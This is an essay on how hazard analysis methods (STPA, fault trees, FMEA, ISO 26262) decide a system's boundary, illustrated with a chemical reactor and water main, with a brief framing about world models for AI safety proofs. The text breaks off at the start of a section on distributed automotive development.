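# Drawing the system boundary in STPA, ISO 26262, fault trees and FMEA, and what it offers AI world models

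## What does it mean to draw a boundary in a hazard analysis?

A hazard analysis is a study of how an engineered system could do harm. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) repeats a description of it as "investigating an accident before it occurs". Engineers do it while they can still change the system's design or the way people run it. They look for sequences of events that could end in death, injury, pollution or another outcome that the people concerned would not accept. But first they have to draw a boundary around what they are studying: which equipment and people belong to the system, what counts as its surroundings, and how far down into the parts they will look. The analysis may miss causes that fall outside this boundary.

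Four engineering practices handle this choice differently. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts map the people and machines that give commands, and the feedback they receive, then work out how a command could cause harm. ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers apply it to an "item", the system or systems that carry out one function of the vehicle, such as braking. A fault tree is a logic diagram in which analysts trace one undesired event, the top event, back to the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), analysts go through the parts one at a time, list the ways each can fail, and trace the effects on the larger system.

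Fault trees and FMEA are decades old. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers both and discusses boundaries with some care in its first chapter. STPA is newer, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives step-by-step instructions for it. MIT's list of work on the method includes a July 2024 evaluation in which specialists from the US, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation body and NASA tried it on real systems.

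People who hope to prove AI systems safe face the same problem. Such a proof holds within a world model, a model of how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and somebody has to decide what that model includes.

### A reactor, and the words for describing it

Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* teaches STPA using a small chemical plant. A toxic catalyst flows into a reactor, where the reaction produces heat and pressure. Water and a condenser provide cooling. A computer opens and closes the catalyst and cooling water valves, and an operator starts and stops the process. For illustration, we add three parts that are not in Thomas's example: a town near the plant, a wind that can blow from the plant toward the town, and a water main that feeds the cooling valve but also serves other customers.

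A chemical plant can be dangerous even when nothing breaks. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson discusses an accident at a British batch reactor in which every component, including the software, worked as specified. The requirements did not specify the order in which the valves should open and close, and the reactor overheats if it gets catalyst without cooling water.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Thomas names two for the reactor, deaths from exposure to the toxic chemical and economic loss. A hazard, in STPA, is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Thomas's two hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. A release may kill nobody if the wind is blowing away from the town, but it is still a hazard because on another day it would kill people. People in aviation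 often call a mountain a hazard, whereas for Leveson the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to one. Leveson also excludes any state that the system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in the air can always crash, but being in the air does not count as a hazard, because the designers of air traffic control cannot keep aircraft on the ground.

Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together as a whole toward a common goal. Vesely and colleagues define it as "an interacting collection of discrete elements" and add that an analyst must be able to identify it, which admits the plumbing of a house but rules out Dante's Inferno. Leveson and Thomas don't require the components to interact, since they may have nothing in common except the goal. Both handbooks agree that a system needs a purpose. The line where the system ends is its external boundary.

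The system's environment is everything outside that line that can affect the system or be affected by it. The second condition matters because it includes things like a town near a nuclear reactor, which does nothing to the reactor but stands to suffer most from it. Leveson and Thomas at one point count only things whose behaviour can affect the state of the system, which, read strictly, would exclude the town. But their own example of a nuclear plant includes the nearby city among the factors in a loss, so they can hardly mean it strictly.

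An interface is a point where matter, energy, information or commands cross the external boundary. The cooling pipe is an interface if the main is outside the boundary, and the start button is one if the operator is outside. Vesely and colleagues compare this to thermodynamics, where a student marks off a volume, with real or imaginary walls, and accounts for the mass and energy that enter and leave. They also expect problems at interfaces, particularly when separate firms or departments each set the boundary of their own part. One of them had worked when young as a draftsman on minesweepers, in an office with separate sections for the hull, wiring, plumbing and other systems. When the office put together the drawings for the gyro room, it found that the door would not open properly because a drain from the toilet on the deck above was in the way.

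Analysts still have to make assumptions about whatever they leave outside the system. A boundary assumption is a stated belief about something outside the system, and the result of the analysis depends on that belief. For example, analysts might assume that the water main will always supply enough water to cool the reactor. The term is not Leveson and Thomas's, but the practice is close to theirs. They want a specification to identify what lies within the boundary, under the designers' control, and what belongs to the environment, which the designers can only make assumptions about.

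The reactor vessel, valves, condenser and computer plainly belong to the system. It is less clear whether the operator does. The operator gives the plant its start and stop commands, which is a good reason to include one, but Leveson complains that engineers often draw "convenient boundaries around the technical components" and rely on training for the rest. The shared water main is also hard to place. The cooling valve can open on command and still let too little water through if other customers are using a lot of it, and the plant's engineers have no control over those customers. Nobody controls the wind, though it determines whether a release reaches anyone. The plant's designers cannot move the town, but a local government can restrict building near the plant and prepare an evacuation, so a study for the local government might well include the town. STPA's usual rule is to include what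 the designers have some control over, which puts the wind outside the system and leaves more room for dispute about the main.

### How wide, how fine and for how long

In 1981, Vesely and colleagues explained boundaries using a wired telephone on a desk. The system could be just the instrument, or it could also include the line to the wall, the jack, the wires out to the pole and the junction box on the pole. It could extend further, to the switching equipment of the local area, the nation and the world. They say the choice depends partly on the complaint. If the bell is too quiet to hear from a remote part of the house, the external boundary can sit close around the instrument. If there is static on the line, the boundary has to be much further out, because the source could be far away.

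The limit of resolution, also called the internal boundary, is the level of detail below which the analysts do not look. They could treat a telephone as a single unit, or break it down into its screws and transmitter, or in principle into molecules and atoms. The smallest pieces they choose become the elements of the system, and the analysis covers how those elements interact but not what happens inside them.

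The external boundary determines how much an analysis covers, and the limit of resolution determines how detailed it is. Readers can easily mistake detail for coverage, because a study that examines every screw in the cooling valve may look thorough even if it omits the main.

The system also has a boundary in time. Someone who trades in their car every two years needs a different maintenance policy from someone who means to run the same car for as long as possible. The physical boundary may shift between phases of operation or after a design change, and Vesely and colleagues say analysts should review it each time. Similarly, they treat a four-engine aircraft that has lost an engine as a new system, with different landing characteristics. If it loses two, there are six possible new systems, depending on which two.

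For the reactor, time matters mostly because the town changes. Leveson points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that companies may build dangerous plants far from population centres, but people then move closer over the years to be near their jobs or because the land is cheap. An analysis based on the surroundings at opening will go out of date even if the plant stays the same.

### Why the line moves

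Vesely and colleagues allow that an analyst could correctly define the same system in different ways when asking whether it will do its job, whether it can fail in some hazardous way, or whether it will cost more than planned. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about an airport. An airline can correctly see it as check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while the businesses in the terminal can correctly see it as shops and customers.

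The purpose of an analysis can make a large difference to where its boundary should go. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, hardware failure makes a system unavailable with a probability of one in a million per month, and staff also shut the system down for five minutes every month to check it. Five minutes is a little over one part in ten thousand of a 720-hour month, so the checks cause about a hundred times as much unavailability as the hardware does. An analyst who drew the boundary around the hardware could assess breakdowns correctly, but the result would be of little use to anyone who needed to know whether the system would be available when called on.

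Money, time and staff also affect where analysts draw the boundary, and usually lead them to move it inward. Someone with poor television reception might like to include the state of the ionosphere in the analysis, but this is hardly practical, and they would do better to look only for the best direction for the roof antenna. That narrows the goal as well as the system. Vesely and colleagues write that when resources run short, analysts must move the boundary in and expect less information from the result. If analysts move it in but still make the original claim, people may believe that a system is far safer than it is.

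Feasibility also determines the limit of resolution. To calculate a probability of failure, analysts do best to stop at components for which they can get failure data, since a finer breakdown would add parts for which they have none.

The *RAFIA STPA glossary*, a guide for software teams from the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework, describes the boundary as an arbitrary construct that need not match any physical edge and may mark only a division of responsibility. That seems right, and it makes recording the choice more important. The glossary also advises teams to write down hazards they cannot control, because somebody else may have to manage them. Vesely and colleagues would like analysts to fix the boundaries before they start and then keep to them, but they accept that analysts may have to change them, for example when the schematics turn out to be less detailed than expected. The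 analysts should then state every change in a main section of their report.

### Reasoning backward and reasoning forward

Analysts can suppose that the whole system has failed in a certain way and work back to the causes, or suppose a fault in one part and work forward to its effects. Vesely and colleagues call the first approach deduction and the second induction. At the reactor, someone working backward starts from a toxic release and traces it to overheating, then to a lack of cooling water. Someone working forward starts with a water valve that sticks shut and follows the consequences to the release.

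FMEA analysts reason forward from failures to their effects, while fault tree analysts reason backward from an unwanted event to its causes. STPA analysts also reason backward, from losses and hazards to causes, but they look for unsafe commands as well as failures. ISO 26262 is a standard rather than a single method, and engineers who follow it may reason in both directions.

Neither direction gives complete coverage. Vesely and colleagues say that nobody can identify every way the components of a fairly complex system might fail, singly and in combination, so time, money and manpower limit the forward methods. They still think those methods are good enough for most systems, probably the vast majority, where a fault tree would not be worth its cost.

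Leveson is harsher, arguing in *Engineering a Safer World* that FMEA is a reliability technique with very limited use for safety, because nobody can find a system's hazards by looking at the behaviour of its parts one by one. An automatic door considered alone might close on someone. The same door in a building might also stop people from getting out in a fire, and on a train it might open between stations. This is a strong argument for first asking what larger system the parts belong to, but a list of failures can still be useful once someone has asked.

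The direction of reasoning also affects whether an analyst notices a dependency that crosses the boundary. An analyst working forward starts with a list of parts, and if the shared main is not on the list, nothing prompts the analyst to ask what happens when its pressure drops. An analyst working backward from a lack of cooling water follows the pipe to where the main comes in, and at least has to decide whether to stop there.

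## How does STPA decide what counts as the system?

A system boundary need not follow any physical edge, so STPA analysts choose the one most useful to them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that, for engineers, this boundary includes the parts "over which the system designers have some control".

Analysts apply this rule partway through the first of STPA's four steps. They start by identifying losses, asking stakeholders what they value. Someone who values electrical power, for instance, contributes "loss of power generation". The analysts then draw the system boundary before writing down any hazards. So a loss can happen well outside the system, but a hazard has to be a state of the system.

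Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to distinguish a hazard from a loss. For people to die, the plant has to release radioactive material, a population has to live close enough, and the wind has to blow toward it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may not be able to control where people live. They can control the release, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) makes a similar distinction for food, where the loss is people dying of food poisoning and the hazard is that food containing pathogens is on sale.

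Leveson's longer argument for the rule is about responsibility. An analyst could define a chemical plant's hazard as death or injury among the residents, but then the plant's designers would have to eliminate something that depends on the weather, where people live and how well the town has prepared. With the boundary drawn around the plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, which the designers can do something about. They are still responsible for giving the local government the information it needs to plan for emergencies.

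Every system is part of a larger one, so Leveson recommends studying the larger system first and passing constraints down to the designers of its parts, rather than always stopping at the plant fence. People with authority over the larger system can remove hazards in ways that the designers of one part cannot. For example, a hazard during a spacecraft launch might be controllable through the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures or the launch control system. Engineers who consider only the spacecraft may have to compromise its design much more than they would if changes to the launch site could help control the hazard.

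### Assuming the worst about the surroundings

For the reactor, the loss is deaths in the town. For that to happen, the plant must release the chemical, the wind must blow toward the town, and people must be there and fail to get away in time. The plant's designers can prevent only the release. Under the worst-case clause in STPA's definition of a hazard, the analyst assumes that the wind is blowing toward the town and that everyone is at home, instead of estimating how often the wind blows that way. If people would die under those conditions, the release is a hazard.

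Let *s* be a state of the system and *e* a state of its environment. Then *s* is a hazard if there is at least one *e*, however rare, among those the analysts allow for, such that *s* and *e* together lead to a loss. If every loss has to come through a hazard, a plant that never enters a hazard state is safe in every *e* the analysts allow for, and showing this doesn't require a weather model. People who want safety proofs for AI systems could define hazards the same way.

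Assuming the worst wind from the outset has two drawbacks. The analyst records the same hazard for a plant where the wind blows toward the town one day a year as for one where it blows that way every day. The analyst may also overlook a simple precaution. The operator cannot change the wind but can see which way it is blowing, and could put off a risky start-up until it turns. An analyst who has already assumed the worst wind has no particular reason to think of this.

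Analysts also have to choose the range of environments from which the worst is taken. If they believe that nobody lives near the reactor, they will not consider an environment in which a release kills people in a town, so they will not link the release to that loss. If their range is too broad, almost everything becomes a hazard, because a large enough meteorite would cause a release even from a reactor that was running perfectly. Under this clause, analysts don't have to model how the surroundings behave, but they still have to know what the surroundings could contain.

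The surroundings can also get worse after the system is already committed. Ladkin (1998), in a paper on the definitions of hazard and risk, recalls a storm near Dallas-Fort Worth airport in the 1980s that went from level 2 to level 4 while a weather observer was in the bathroom. An airliner flew into it and crashed. Ladkin argues that the "conditions" in the definition should therefore include not only the state at one moment but also patterns of behaviour, such as everything a severe storm may do over several minutes.

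### The reactor's hazards, with and without the town

Leveson and Thomas give three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state or condition of the system, rather than a fault in one component or a state of the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be something to prevent, so an aircraft being in the air does not count.

Some illustrative statements about the reactor fail these criteria for a hazard. "The cooling valve sticks" is a possible cause of a hazard, but it concerns only one component. "The wind blows toward the town" describes the environment. "The reactor contains toxic catalyst" is a state of the system that could lead to deaths, but the plant cannot make its product without the catalyst. "The plant is in an unsafe state" is circular, and Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who write hazards like this struggle later and miss important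 cases.

A well-formed hazard names the system, the unsafe condition and the losses it can lead to. Analysts invert the condition to get a constraint, which they link to the hazard. They can also write constraints on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

The table applies the template to the reactor. The losses and the first two hazards come from Thomas. The links, the constraints and everything about the town are illustrative.

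| | Boundary around the plant | Boundary around the plant and the town's evacuation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | L-1: People die from exposure to the toxic chemical.<br>L-2: Economic loss. | L-1 and L-2, unchanged. |
| Hazards | H-1: The plant releases the toxic chemical. [L-1, L-2]<br>H-2: The plant is unable to make the product. [L-2] | H-1 and H-2, unchanged.<br>H-3: Residents are still within reach of the chemical after a release. [L-1]<br>H-4: The evacuation takes residents into the chemical. [L-1] |
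| Constraints | SC-1: The plant must not release the toxic chemical. [H-1]<br>SC-2: The plant must remain able to make the product. [H-2]<br>SC-3: If the plant releases the chemical, staff must detect it and act to limit exposure. [H-1] | SC-1 to SC-3, with a duty added to SC-3 to alert the town within a set time.<br>SC-4: The town must get residents out of reach before the chemical arrives. [H-3]<br>SC-5: The evacuation must avoid the chemical's path. [H-4] |
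| Assumed to go badly | The wind blows toward the town, people are at home and nobody leaves in time. | The wind blows toward the town, and may turn during the evacuation. |

Both original hazards remain when the boundary moves, because a release must still be prevented. The two new hazards come from what the first analyst had assumed. When the boundary was around the plant, a failed evacuation was part of the worst case, and nobody had to design anything to avoid it. Moving the boundary means somebody has to specify how quickly the alarm must reach the town and which roads people should take.

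### How much control is enough?

Leveson and Thomas are not consistent about how much control puts something inside the system boundary. They include whatever the designers have "some control" over, but in the next sentence they say that losses may involve aspects of the environment over which the designer or operator has "only partial control or no control at all". Partial control is some control, so anything the designers can partly influence seems to belong both inside the system and in its environment.

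Many cases are still easy to decide. Ladkin, who accepts control as a way of drawing the boundary, puts an airport's runway surface inside the system because staff can clear snow from it, and the weather outside because they have to wait for it to improve. The reactor's water main is harder to place. The plant might negotiate a guaranteed supply with the water company or reduce its own demand, but it cannot stop a fire brigade from drawing on the same pipe.

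It may help to ask what kind of control the designers have. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) lists four conditions for controlling something, taken from the cyberneticist Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the thing's state, a way to find out that state, and a model of the thing. Thomas offers these as conditions for managing safety, not as a test for boundaries, but they distinguish finding out a state from being able to change it. A pressure gauge could give the plant very good readings of the main even if the plant could do little to change the pressure. An analyst could reasonably leave the main outside the system and put the gauge, a reserve tank and the computer's response to low pressure inside.

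The boundary also depends on who commissions the work, because the rule refers to "the system designers". A plant's engineers, a water company and a local government would each draw a different boundary around the same reactor while following the rule correctly. This matters more as organisations begin to demand STPA from one another. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports that government bodies, large organisations and supply chains now require it. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) gives two defence examples: a contractor whose contract mandates STPA, and a government safety group that applies it during a review. The contractor controls the product, while the government may also control how people use it.

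Sometimes the commissioning body also chooses the hazards. Leveson notes that the US Department of Defense requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four hazards, including a nuclear yield from a weapon involved in an accident.

If each party analyzes only what it controls, they may all miss something that falls between them. The water main could easily be missed this way, since the plant's engineers may regard it as the water company's business, and the water company may not know that a toxic reactor depends on it. Leveson's advice to study the larger system first is the right answer, but it works only if somebody has the authority and the money to do so.

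An accident investigator can draw the boundary much wider. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, where the protection devices worked as designed but the design was flawed. The analysis covers the equipment, the operators, the company's management and the Dutch regulators. The regulators mostly checked that Shell had the right documented procedures, and they did not act when it departed from its own safety management system. Reactor designers do not control regulators, so the analysis fits the rule only if "designers" includes whoever could redesign the regulation. Read that way, the rule gives little guidance until someone has named the designers.

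### Causes that nobody controls

The main raises a further problem because it acts before the hazard occurs. The worst-case clause in the definition covers what happens between a hazard and a loss, such as the wind carrying a release to the town, but not how the surroundings help cause the hazard.

In the reactor tutorial, Thomas derives constraints on the valves, such as requiring the computer to open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open. The computer could satisfy all of them and the reactor would still overheat if the water main were almost dry.

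STPA analysts are supposed to catch this in the fourth step, when they look for the causes of hazards. Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider external disturbances such as lightning, a bird in an engine or a wet runway. Thomas's diagram of possible causes includes a missing or wrong input to the process, and cooling water is such an input. Analysts can therefore consider a cause that the boundary excluded, and the resulting requirement applies to something the designers control. For example, the computer might have to close the catalyst valve whenever the flow of cooling water drops below a set rate.

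This arrangement is reasonable, but it works only if somebody thinks of the main when they read a general prompt about inputs. A reader who sees only the list of hazards will not learn that the main matters. Leveson and Thomas sometimes put the worst case into a constraint, as when they require an airframe to keep its integrity "under worst-case conditions". A similar constraint on the reactor would require enough cooling at the lowest pressure the main could have, and an engineer would then have to find out what that pressure is.

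### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin disputes the definitions of hazard and risk in Leveson's 1995 book *Safeware*, which he considers a careful summary of engineering usage. The book defines a hazard as a system state that leads "inevitably" to an accident when combined with other conditions in the environment. Risk combines the hazard's likelihood and severity with its duration and the likelihood that it leads to an accident.

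To test these definitions, Ladkin invents a world of three objects, *x*, *y* and *z*. Each can move from stage 1 to stage 2 and then to stage 3, but never back. They move one at a time, and at any moment every possible move is equally likely. The system consists of *x* and *y*, which both start at stage 1. The environment is *z*, which is equally likely to start at any stage. The system succeeds if *y* reaches stage 3 while *x* is still at stage 1. A loss occurs if *x* is at stage 1, *y* at stage 2 and *z* at stage 3 at the same time.

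The loss can happen in two ways. In the first, which has a probability of 5/81 (about 6%), *y* moves to stage 2 and *z* later moves to stage 3. The system is in a hazard state before the loss, because once *y* is at stage 2, *z* moving to stage 3 is enough to cause it. In the second, which has a probability of 13/54 (about 24%), *z* is already at stage 3 when *y* moves to stage 2. Just before that move, *x* and *y* were both at stage 1. Ladkin argues that this was not a hazard state because the accident was not inevitable even in the worst environment, since *x* might have moved instead and the loss would not have happened.

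The total probability of a loss is 49/162, about 30%. Roughly four-fifths of that comes from accidents with no hazard before them, so a risk estimate based on hazards would miss most of it.

Ladkin considers several repairs. Analysts could drop the requirement that an accident be inevitable and count any state from which one is likely enough as a hazard. If the threshold is above 13/54, the gap remains, and if it is below, every state from which an accident is possible becomes a hazard. They could count the loss state itself as a hazard, but then calculating the risk from hazards just means calculating the probability of the loss, which the hazards were meant to help with. A US military standard defines a hazard as a prerequisite of an accident. Under that definition the state with *z* at 3 counts, but the hazard is now a state of the system and its environment together.

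Ladkin also claims, mistakenly, that no plausible arithmetic leads from the probability of the hazard, 7/27, to the 5/81 for accidents that pass through it. Multiplication would need a factor of 5/21, which Ladkin rejects because no path, state or transition in this world has a probability with 21 in the denominator. But 5/21 is exactly the conditional probability of an accident, given that the system has entered the hazard state. It is a weighted average of the chance of a loss if *z* is at stage 1 when the hazard begins (1/9) and if *z* is at stage 2 (1/3). To calculate that average, however, an analyst has to know how often each case occurs, which is information about the environment that the worst-case clause was meant to make unnecessary.

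One possible reply is that the wording has changed. Leveson and Thomas leave out "inevitably", though they still say that a hazard "will lead to a loss", and Leveson now describes a hazardous state as one for which there are conditions under which a loss "can occur". With "can", the starting state in Ladkin's example would count as hazardous. But the system has to start there, and STPA does not count states the system needs to be in as hazards, so the new wording alone does not solve the problem.

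A better reply is that STPA analysts identify hazards in order to prevent them. Every loss in Ladkin's world occurs with the system at *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. If analysts call that state a hazard even when the loss occurs at the same moment, a constraint against it prevents both kinds of accident. At the reactor, the loss and the hazard coincide when the wind is already blowing toward the town as the release starts, and hardly anyone would say that the plant had an accident without a hazard.

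Ladkin's system must pass through that state to reach its goal, so banning the state outright would also stop the system from succeeding. A designer would have to let *y* move only when *z* is not at stage 3, and then get *y* through stage 2 before *z* arrives. STPA can express this kind of requirement because Thomas describes an unsafe command partly by its context, which can include the state of the environment. Ladkin concedes that the invented system has no apparent control, so it is a poor test of a method for designing controls.

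Leveson can also reject the definition of risk, because STAMP, the theory of accidents on which STPA rests, defines risk by "the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints", not by probability and severity. On this view, an analyst does not need to derive 49/162 from the hazards. But somebody deciding whether to allow houses near the reactor may well want to know how many deaths to expect. *Definitions and Terminology*, a chapter on the same website as Ladkin's paper, defines risk as the expected value of harm, a definition it traces to De Moivre in 1711. Calculating the expected harm to the town requires the frequency of the wind as well as the frequency of releases, so an analyst who has left the weather out of the model would have to put it back.

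## Who and what belongs in an STPA control structure?

Once STPA analysts have listed the hazards, they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what they control and what feedback they receive. Leveson and Thomas let the first version include surroundings outside the system boundary, and they use later versions to add detail about the part that designers can change. But their next sentence defines the boundary by the diagram's scope, so their handbook is unclear about how the two relate. It seems best to keep them separate. The water company can then be outside the reactor's system and still belong in the diagram, because its decisions could overheat the reactor.

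### Controllers, commands and beliefs

The diagram consists of loops in which a controller sends control actions (commands) to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It chooses commands using a control algorithm, which is how it makes decisions, and a process model, which is its beliefs about the process and anything else that bears on the decision. In software, the control algorithm is code and the process model is a set of stored values such as "water valve open". In a person, training, procedures and experience shape the control algorithm, and analysts usually call the process model a mental model.

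Leveson and Thomas arrange the control loops vertically by authority, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. A computer that commands a valve is also a controlled process, because the operator commands the computer. The arrows represent information rather than wires or pipes, and the diagram usually omits purely physical relations, such as how fire might spread between components. Analysts can add inputs that are neither commands nor feedback, and cooling water has to be included this way.

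It isn't always obvious who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas decide by looking at goals and authority rather than influence. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control responds at once, but the declaration is feedback because pilots have no authority over the controllers. A wrong label usually does little damage. An analyst who marks a command as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe commands, but should find the same scenarios later when looking for bad feedback. A command arrow also doesn't imply obedience, since pilots sometimes ignore instructions, in some cases rightly.

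Analysts start with very few boxes. For an aircraft, Leveson and Thomas begin with the flight crew as a single box, the automation and the physical aircraft. Then they zoom in on the wheel brakes and add a brake control unit. They list the unit's responsibilities and work out from each one what the unit must track and what feedback it needs. For example, the unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect when the aircraft is skidding. They draw the two controllers inside the unit only later.

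By the same reasoning, the reactor's computer needs information about the water flow as well as the position of the valve. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* calls for the software to check the flow before it opens the catalyst valve.

### The reactor at two widths

The table gives two versions of the reactor's control structure. The operator, the computer and their commands come from Thomas's tutorial, and everything else is illustrative.

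| Version | Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Operator | Start the process; stop it | Status and alarms from the computer | Whether the process is running and the computer is working |
| Both | Computer | Open or close the catalyst valve; open or close the water valve | Valve positions, reactor temperature | Whether the reactor has enough cooling |
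| Wider only | Plant management | Set the production schedule; issue operating procedures | Shift reports | Whether the plant can run safely on the dates it has chosen |
| Wider only | Regulator | Grant a permit; order a shutdown | Safety reports, inspections | Whether management is keeping the hazards under control |
| Wider only | Water company | Lower the pressure in the main; restore it | Pressure readings, complaints | Which customers depend on a steady supply |

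The narrow version places the operator above the computer and the computer above the reactor, but doesn't show where the cooling water comes from. The wider version adds management above the operator and the regulator above management. It also places the water company to one side, above the water main, and shows water from the main entering the reactor as an input. The company sends notices of planned work to plant management, but neither commands the other.

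Next the analysts take each command and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. They ask whether the hazard could arise because the controller fails to give the command, because it gives the command at all, because it does so too early, too late or out of order, or because the command stops too soon or lasts too long. Both versions of the reactor produce "The computer opens the catalyst valve while no cooling water is flowing [H-1]", where H-1 is the release of the toxic chemical. Only the wider version produces this one:

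- The water company lowers the pressure in the main while the reactor contains catalyst [H-1].

An analyst with the narrow diagram would have no reason to write it, because nobody in that diagram can lower the pressure.

The context has to be the true state of affairs. Leveson and Thomas leave the controller's mistaken beliefs to the fourth step, in which analysts write loss scenarios to explain how the unsafe command could come about. In an illustrative scenario for the reactor, the water company plans to repair a pipe at night, when most customers use little water. Its records list the plant as an ordinary industrial customer, so it sends the usual notice. Someone in the plant's office assumes the notice is about the washrooms and files it. That night the operator starts a batch. The computer opens the water valve, receives the signal that the valve is open, and adds catalyst. Too little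 water comes through, so the reactor overheats and the plant releases the chemical, even though every piece of equipment has worked.

Analysts doing the narrower analysis could still have the computer close the catalyst valve when the water flow drops, but the catalyst already in the reactor would go on producing heat. The wider analysis could lead them to stop the problem earlier. For example, the water company could agree to telephone the control room and wait for confirmation before it lowers the pressure. The plant's designers cannot impose this, though the regulator might make it a condition of the permit.

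Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, since that might mean theft. When the ferries carried these cars with their engines off, the device disabled them, and they could not drive off at the other end. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Someone analysing only the car could easily have concluded that the device worked.

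### How the surroundings come back in

Anything without a box in the control structure, such as weather or other users of the main, can still enter the analysis through the loss scenarios. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to explain both why a controller would give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not have its intended effect. One outside condition can cause both problems. On a wet runway, an aircraft's wheels may slide over the water and turn too slowly, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as still in the air and does not brake. The same water can also keep the aircraft from slowing down when the controller does brake. An analyst who considers only how rain makes runways slippery would miss the first scenario.

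Low pressure in the reactor's water main could also starve the reactor of cooling and mislead the operator (this example is illustrative). An operator who checks the pressure gauge before start-up, when little water is moving, may see a normal reading that drops as soon as the valve opens.

The water company needs a box in the control structure because somebody could change how it makes decisions about the water main. The fire brigade also makes decisions about the main, but it doesn't need a box. Nobody is going to tell it not to fight a fire, so the analyst loses little by treating its demand for water as a disturbance and designing for it.

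### People as controllers

When analysts look for unsafe commands, they treat people the same way as software, but it is harder to explain why a person would give such a command. A person who supervises a computer needs a model of the process and another of the computer, and either can be wrong. People also change how they make decisions as they work. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of drivers who test a rental car's brakes before taking it onto a highway. Operators may experiment in the same way to diagnose a fault, and an analyst who assumes they will simply follow the written procedure will miss this.

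Bad feedback can mislead a careful operator. Leveson writes that in several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to open or close and relied on an indicator that showed only that the valve had power.

Managers and regulators are controllers too. Harrington (2025) argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that hazard analyses tend to include people only as operators. Before the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, analysts had studied the aircraft's components and the pilots had trained extensively. But there was little safety analysis of the management structure behind the decision to handle a known design flaw by changing the automatic controls instead of the aircraft.

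In Harrington's example of an unsafe command by a regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not audit a manufacturer whose devices perform below standard. In one scenario, the agency holds no audit even though performance reports show the problem. In another, the reports don't show it, and only in that case would better reports help. Just blaming "human error" or "inadequate oversight" would not show which remedy to try.

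### Congress, regulators and insurers

Leveson's general diagram for a regulated industry, in *Engineering a Safer World*, has Congress at the top, with regulators, industry associations, unions, insurers and courts below it, then company management, and the physical process at the bottom. The diagram has separate halves for development and operation because an aircraft manufacturer, for example, may directly control only development. The manufacturer therefore has to tell the airlines what its safety analysis assumed about how they would operate the aircraft.

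After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority to take safety-related technical decisions away from programme managers. Leveson's group at MIT applied STPA to this new management structure. The group defined the hazard as "poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss". Its diagram ran from Congress and the White House, through NASA's administrator and chief engineer, down to the contractors. It included Congress because Congress approves the administrator, sets the budget and passes laws that affect NASA's work.

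The group matched each safety requirement to the people responsible for it and looked for gaps. NASA had provided no channel for complaints about the warrant holders, the officials who exercised the new authority. Its plans also made nobody responsible for ensuring that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Two offices shared responsibility for technical standards without a clear division, so each might leave a standard to the other, or they might issue conflicting standards.

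NASA's review, which relied on experts and interviews, identified about 100 risks. The MIT group, working independently, identified about 250, including all of NASA's. The difference is only limited evidence for including more components in the diagram, because Leveson attributes just a small part of it to the extra components, such as Congress. She says there is no way to know whether NASA's reviewers missed the other risks or considered and dropped them. Many of the 250 were closely related, because people with related jobs create related risks.

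The US drug safety structure is wider still, including Congress, the FDA, drug companies, researchers, scientific journals, insurers, doctors and patients. Insurers are controllers because they choose which drugs to pay for, and those choices can lead to one of the hazards, that patients do not get an effective treatment they need. An analyst who drew only the FDA and the manufacturers could explain how a dangerous drug reaches the market, but would struggle to explain why some patients go without an effective drug because they cannot afford it.

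The diagram also separates offices within the FDA. One office monitors drugs already on sale and can recommend a withdrawal, but only the office that originally approved the drug can order one.

Leveson uses Merck's painkiller Vioxx to examine how the safety structure worked in practice. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck announced the results of a trial in which Vioxx doubled the risk of cardiovascular problems compared with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the patients who took it, and Vioxx stayed on the market until the company withdrew it in September 2004. Leveson says the safety structure looks strong on paper. But the diagram shows each party's responsibilities, which the parties do not always fulfil. Analysts who only copy an organisation chart could end up with a wide diagram that doesn't match how the system actually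 works.

### When each supplier sees one level

Unlike the analysts discussed so far, those in the car industry often cannot examine every part of the system, because a carmaker buys subsystems from suppliers, who buy parts from other suppliers, and all of them have secrets to protect. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) asked in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* whether STPA can work under these conditions.

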